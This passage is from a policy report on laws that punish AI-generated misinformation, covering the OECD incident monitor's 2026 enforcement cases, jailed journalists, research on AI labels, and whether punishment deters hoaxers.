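African and Asian countries passed most of the early laws. Recent growth has been steepest in the UN's group of Western European and similar states, where the number of countries with a law rose from two in 2016 to 14 in 2023. Less free countries tended to legislate earlier and more harshly. However, Chesterman measured freedom with scores from 2024, after the laws had passed, and a harsh speech law can lower a country's score.

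Chesterman also gave each country up to 20 points for the reach of its laws. Half the points depend on whom the laws cover, with one each for creators, platforms and media organisations, two for people who knowingly share misinformation and five for people who share it unknowingly. The other half depend on the state's powers, with one point for ordering corrections, two for removals, three for fines and four for prison. China, Kyrgyzstan, Singapore, Syria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates scored the full 20.

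The score is a rough guide at best. A one-month prison term scores the same as a ten-year term, and covering people who unknowingly share falsehoods scores more than any prison term. China could have scored 20 only if it was counted as covering such people, although its main criminal offence excludes those who believed the story. Chesterman describes the study as one of law in the books and does not try to measure whether the laws work.

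### The OECD's monitor

The largest ongoing collection of cases is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It held about 19,400 entries in late November 2026 and covers every kind of harm from AI, from layoffs to cyberattacks.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how a news story becomes an entry. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI contributed to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. A third model writes the title and summary from three articles, chosen by the ranking of their outlets. The OECD reports that about 1,000 events a day enter this process and between 10 and 30 remain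 at the end. It does not independently check the facts.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. News of an arrest usually appears within that time, but a verdict comes months later and is recorded, if at all, as a separate entry. The monitor therefore records arrests much more reliably than the outcomes of those cases.

China appears often in it because Chinese authorities publish their cases in batches, like the ministry's ten in November, and newspapers reprint them. A country whose police never announce such cases would hardly appear. A single entry can cover many people. The July 2026 entry on fake flood content in China covers 27. In the AI Incident Database, a separate collection, one report covers a series of Chinese rumour cases from late 2023 onwards, most of them in Sichuan.

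The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the data more cautiously. It sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time, which measures journalists' attention rather than the number of incidents.

### Punished falsehoods in 2026

A dozen keyword searches of the monitor turn up 23 entries from 2026 in which authorities acted over AI-generated falsehoods.

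| Country | Entries | People arrested, fined or otherwise penalised | Only accounts, posts or apps | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1, where the target is unclear |
| South Korea | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| India | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1, a police case with no arrest |
| Vietnam | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nigeria, Turkey, United States | 1 each | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 18 | 3 | 2 |

No entry reports a penalty against the developer of a model. The closest case is a Chinese campaign in which authorities removed or penalised 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). Some of the apps may have been AI tools, but the summary does not describe them.

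None of the 23 clearly reports a court conviction either. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Public Harm and Disrupts Disaster Response in China* (2026) mentions "criminal penalties", but the phrase could mean compulsory measures imposed before any trial.

Vietnam and Singapore have punished similar AI hoaxes very differently. A woman in Vietnam's An Giang province made an AI picture of a crocodile in a local canal and reported it to the authorities, who mobilised officials. She was fined 7.5 million dong, less than $300, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Crocodile Image Causes Public Disruption and Fine in An Giang* (2026). Singapore jailed Ye Lin for five weeks over a very similar picture. A man in Da Nang was also fined 7.5 million dong, for an AI-edited picture of a festival's horse mascot, although it did not prompt a search (OECD's *Vietnamese Man Fined for Sharing AI-Altered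 Misinformation Image on Facebook* (2026)). The two fines probably match because Vietnamese law sets a fine at the middle of its range, here 5 to 10 million dong, unless there are aggravating or mitigating circumstances.

South Korean police also froze the profits of a YouTuber who had made AI videos about national security and election fraud, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Videos Spark Misinformation, YouTuber Prosecuted in South Korea* (2026). Freezing profits seems a better response to someone who fakes news for advertising income than a fixed fine, which a popular channel can treat as a business expense.

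Summaries of incidents can leave out the most important fact, such as an arrest. In April 2026 a man in Daejeon, South Korea, made an AI picture of a wolf that had escaped from a zoo. Rescuers changed their search because of it, and police said it had delayed the capture by up to nine days. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Wolf Photo Disrupts Emergency Response in Daejeon* (2026) describes the disruption but not the arrest. The Star's *Man nabbed for spreading AI image of escaped wolf* (2026), an AFP report, covers the arrest and includes a police statement quoting the man as saying he did it "just for fun".

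The tally is only a sample of cases. It omits the monitor's entries on the Zhangjiajie bridge and the Dongpeng video, which would raise China's total to 12, and it contains nothing after 1 September. Several Chinese entries from July concern false disaster reports and may describe the same police cases twice. The tally also has no entry for the United Arab Emirates, where authorities arrested ten people in March over misleading videos, some of them AI-made scenes of explosions and burning landmarks, according to Dawn. The table is therefore fair evidence that authorities mostly punish users, but it is a poor guide to which countries punish the most.

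### Journalists in prison

Counts of jailed journalists began long before AI cases, and they show how governments use false-news offences when the falsehood is a matter of opinion. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group in New York, has counted imprisoned journalists since 1992. It found nine held on false-news charges in 2016, 28 in 2018 and 34 in 2020. The rise roughly coincides with the spread of misinformation laws, though Egypt held 19 of the 28 journalists counted in 2018.

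Only a minority of jailed journalists are still held on false news charges. On 1 December 2025, 330 journalists were in prison worldwide, including 50 in China and 30 in Myanmar, according to Vanguard's *Over 300 journalists behind bars for fifth straight year* (2026). CPJ's *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive* reports that 61% were held on "anti-state" charges, such as terrorism. An analysis published by BAJ, the Belarusian journalists' association, lists false news after anti-state charges, alongside incitement and defamation.

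These figures understate the problem in some places. China was among the worst jailers of journalists in 2018 but had only one in the false-news column, because its prosecutors prefer other charges. That column would not include Zhang Zhan, who was convicted of picking quarrels. The census also records a single day, so it misses almost everyone who serves ten days of administrative detention. It covers only journalists, so it would not include a doctor like Li Wenliang.

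### Warnings and AI labels

Researchers have tested labels far more than punishment, mostly by showing posts to volunteers online. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg and colleagues showed misleading AI images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Some labels said that AI had made the image, and others warned that the image could mislead. Every label made people less likely to believe the post's claim, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share the post or engage with it in other ways.

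AI labels also lower trust in things that are true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even if the headline was true or a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. A labelling duty is therefore an imprecise way to counter falsehood, because it can also reduce trust in an accurate AI illustration that an honest user has labelled.

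Labelling only some false headlines can also make people more willing to share the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 Americans which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, people were willing to share about 30% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, people were willing to share 16% of the marked ones and 36% of the unmarked ones, presumably because they assumed that somebody had checked the unmarked ones.

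In practice, labelling is very inconsistent. According to an entry in the OECD monitor, more than 2,500 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered political content, including over 1,100 deepfakes, circulated on social media during Brazil's 2026 elections, and most lacked the label that the electoral rules require. This doesn't prove the rules had no effect, because nobody knows how many such pieces would have circulated without them.

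A deepfake may influence people even when they believe a warning that it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, the psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky showed volunteers a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants still relied on the confession when judging guilt, including some who accepted that the video was fake. The experiments were small, with fewer than 300 people each.

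Platforms can also slow the spread of falsehoods. After the Indian lynchings of 2018, WhatsApp limited how many chats a user could forward a message to. A study that Chesterman cites, based on data from India, Brazil and Indonesia, found that such limits delay a message's spread in public groups but don't stop it.

### Whether punishment deters

No study appears to have isolated the effect of criminal enforcement on AI-generated falsehoods. The experiments above concern people who see or share a post, and most measure what they say they would do. Hardly any research covers the people who make the falsehoods.

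The closest evidence is about other kinds of online conduct. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Pan and Siegel (2020) analysed more than 300 million tweets, along with Google searches, from before and after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known critics. The critics became quieter after prison, but their followers criticised the government more, and other prominent Saudis carried on as before. Arrests might deter hoaxers better than dissidents, because someone who fakes a flood to gain followers has no cause for others to rally around. The followers' reaction is more relevant to India, where several arrests were for mocking politicians.

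A British example is more encouraging for police. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier and colleagues studied websites that knock a chosen target offline for a small fee, a crime popular with teenagers. For about six months, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for these sites that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones kept rising. The advertisements cost far less than prosecutions. Like many people who post AI hoaxes, the customers were casual users who may not have realised they were committing a crime.

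Criminologists have long found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. If that holds here, China's frequent short detentions should deter more than Italy's maximum sentence of five years. But China's total of 8,000 rumour cases in about six months does not show whether they do, because the total rises when police look harder as well as when people spread more rumours.

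### A study that could settle it

A useful study would first need a measure of falsehoods that does not come from the police. Researchers could randomly sample a platform's posts every week and have fact-checkers classify them without knowing when or where each was posted.

The simplest test would randomly assign users of a platform or AI tool to see either a neutral reminder to label their videos or a notice that spreading false disaster reports is a crime, with a recent local case. Any later difference in posting between the groups would be the effect of the threat. If one user in 1,000 goes on to post an AI-generated falsehood, the study would need roughly 220,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% fall in that rate, so only a large company or a government could run it.

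Researchers would also have to study enforcement, since a notice is not an arrest. Italy would be a good place to do this because the offence it introduced in October 2025 covers harmful deepfakes of real people but not scenes with invented ones. Researchers could count both kinds of video in Italy and Spain before and after the offence took effect, and again after the first publicised convictions. A fall only in deepfakes of real people, and only in Italy, would be strong evidence that the law had worked. The same Italian law also lets judges increase sentences for other crimes committed with AI, which would complicate the comparison slightly.

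Either study should also count satire and accurate reports of real disasters. If those fell as much as the hoaxes did, the law would have deterred people from posting them too, including some who might have warned their neighbours about a real flood.
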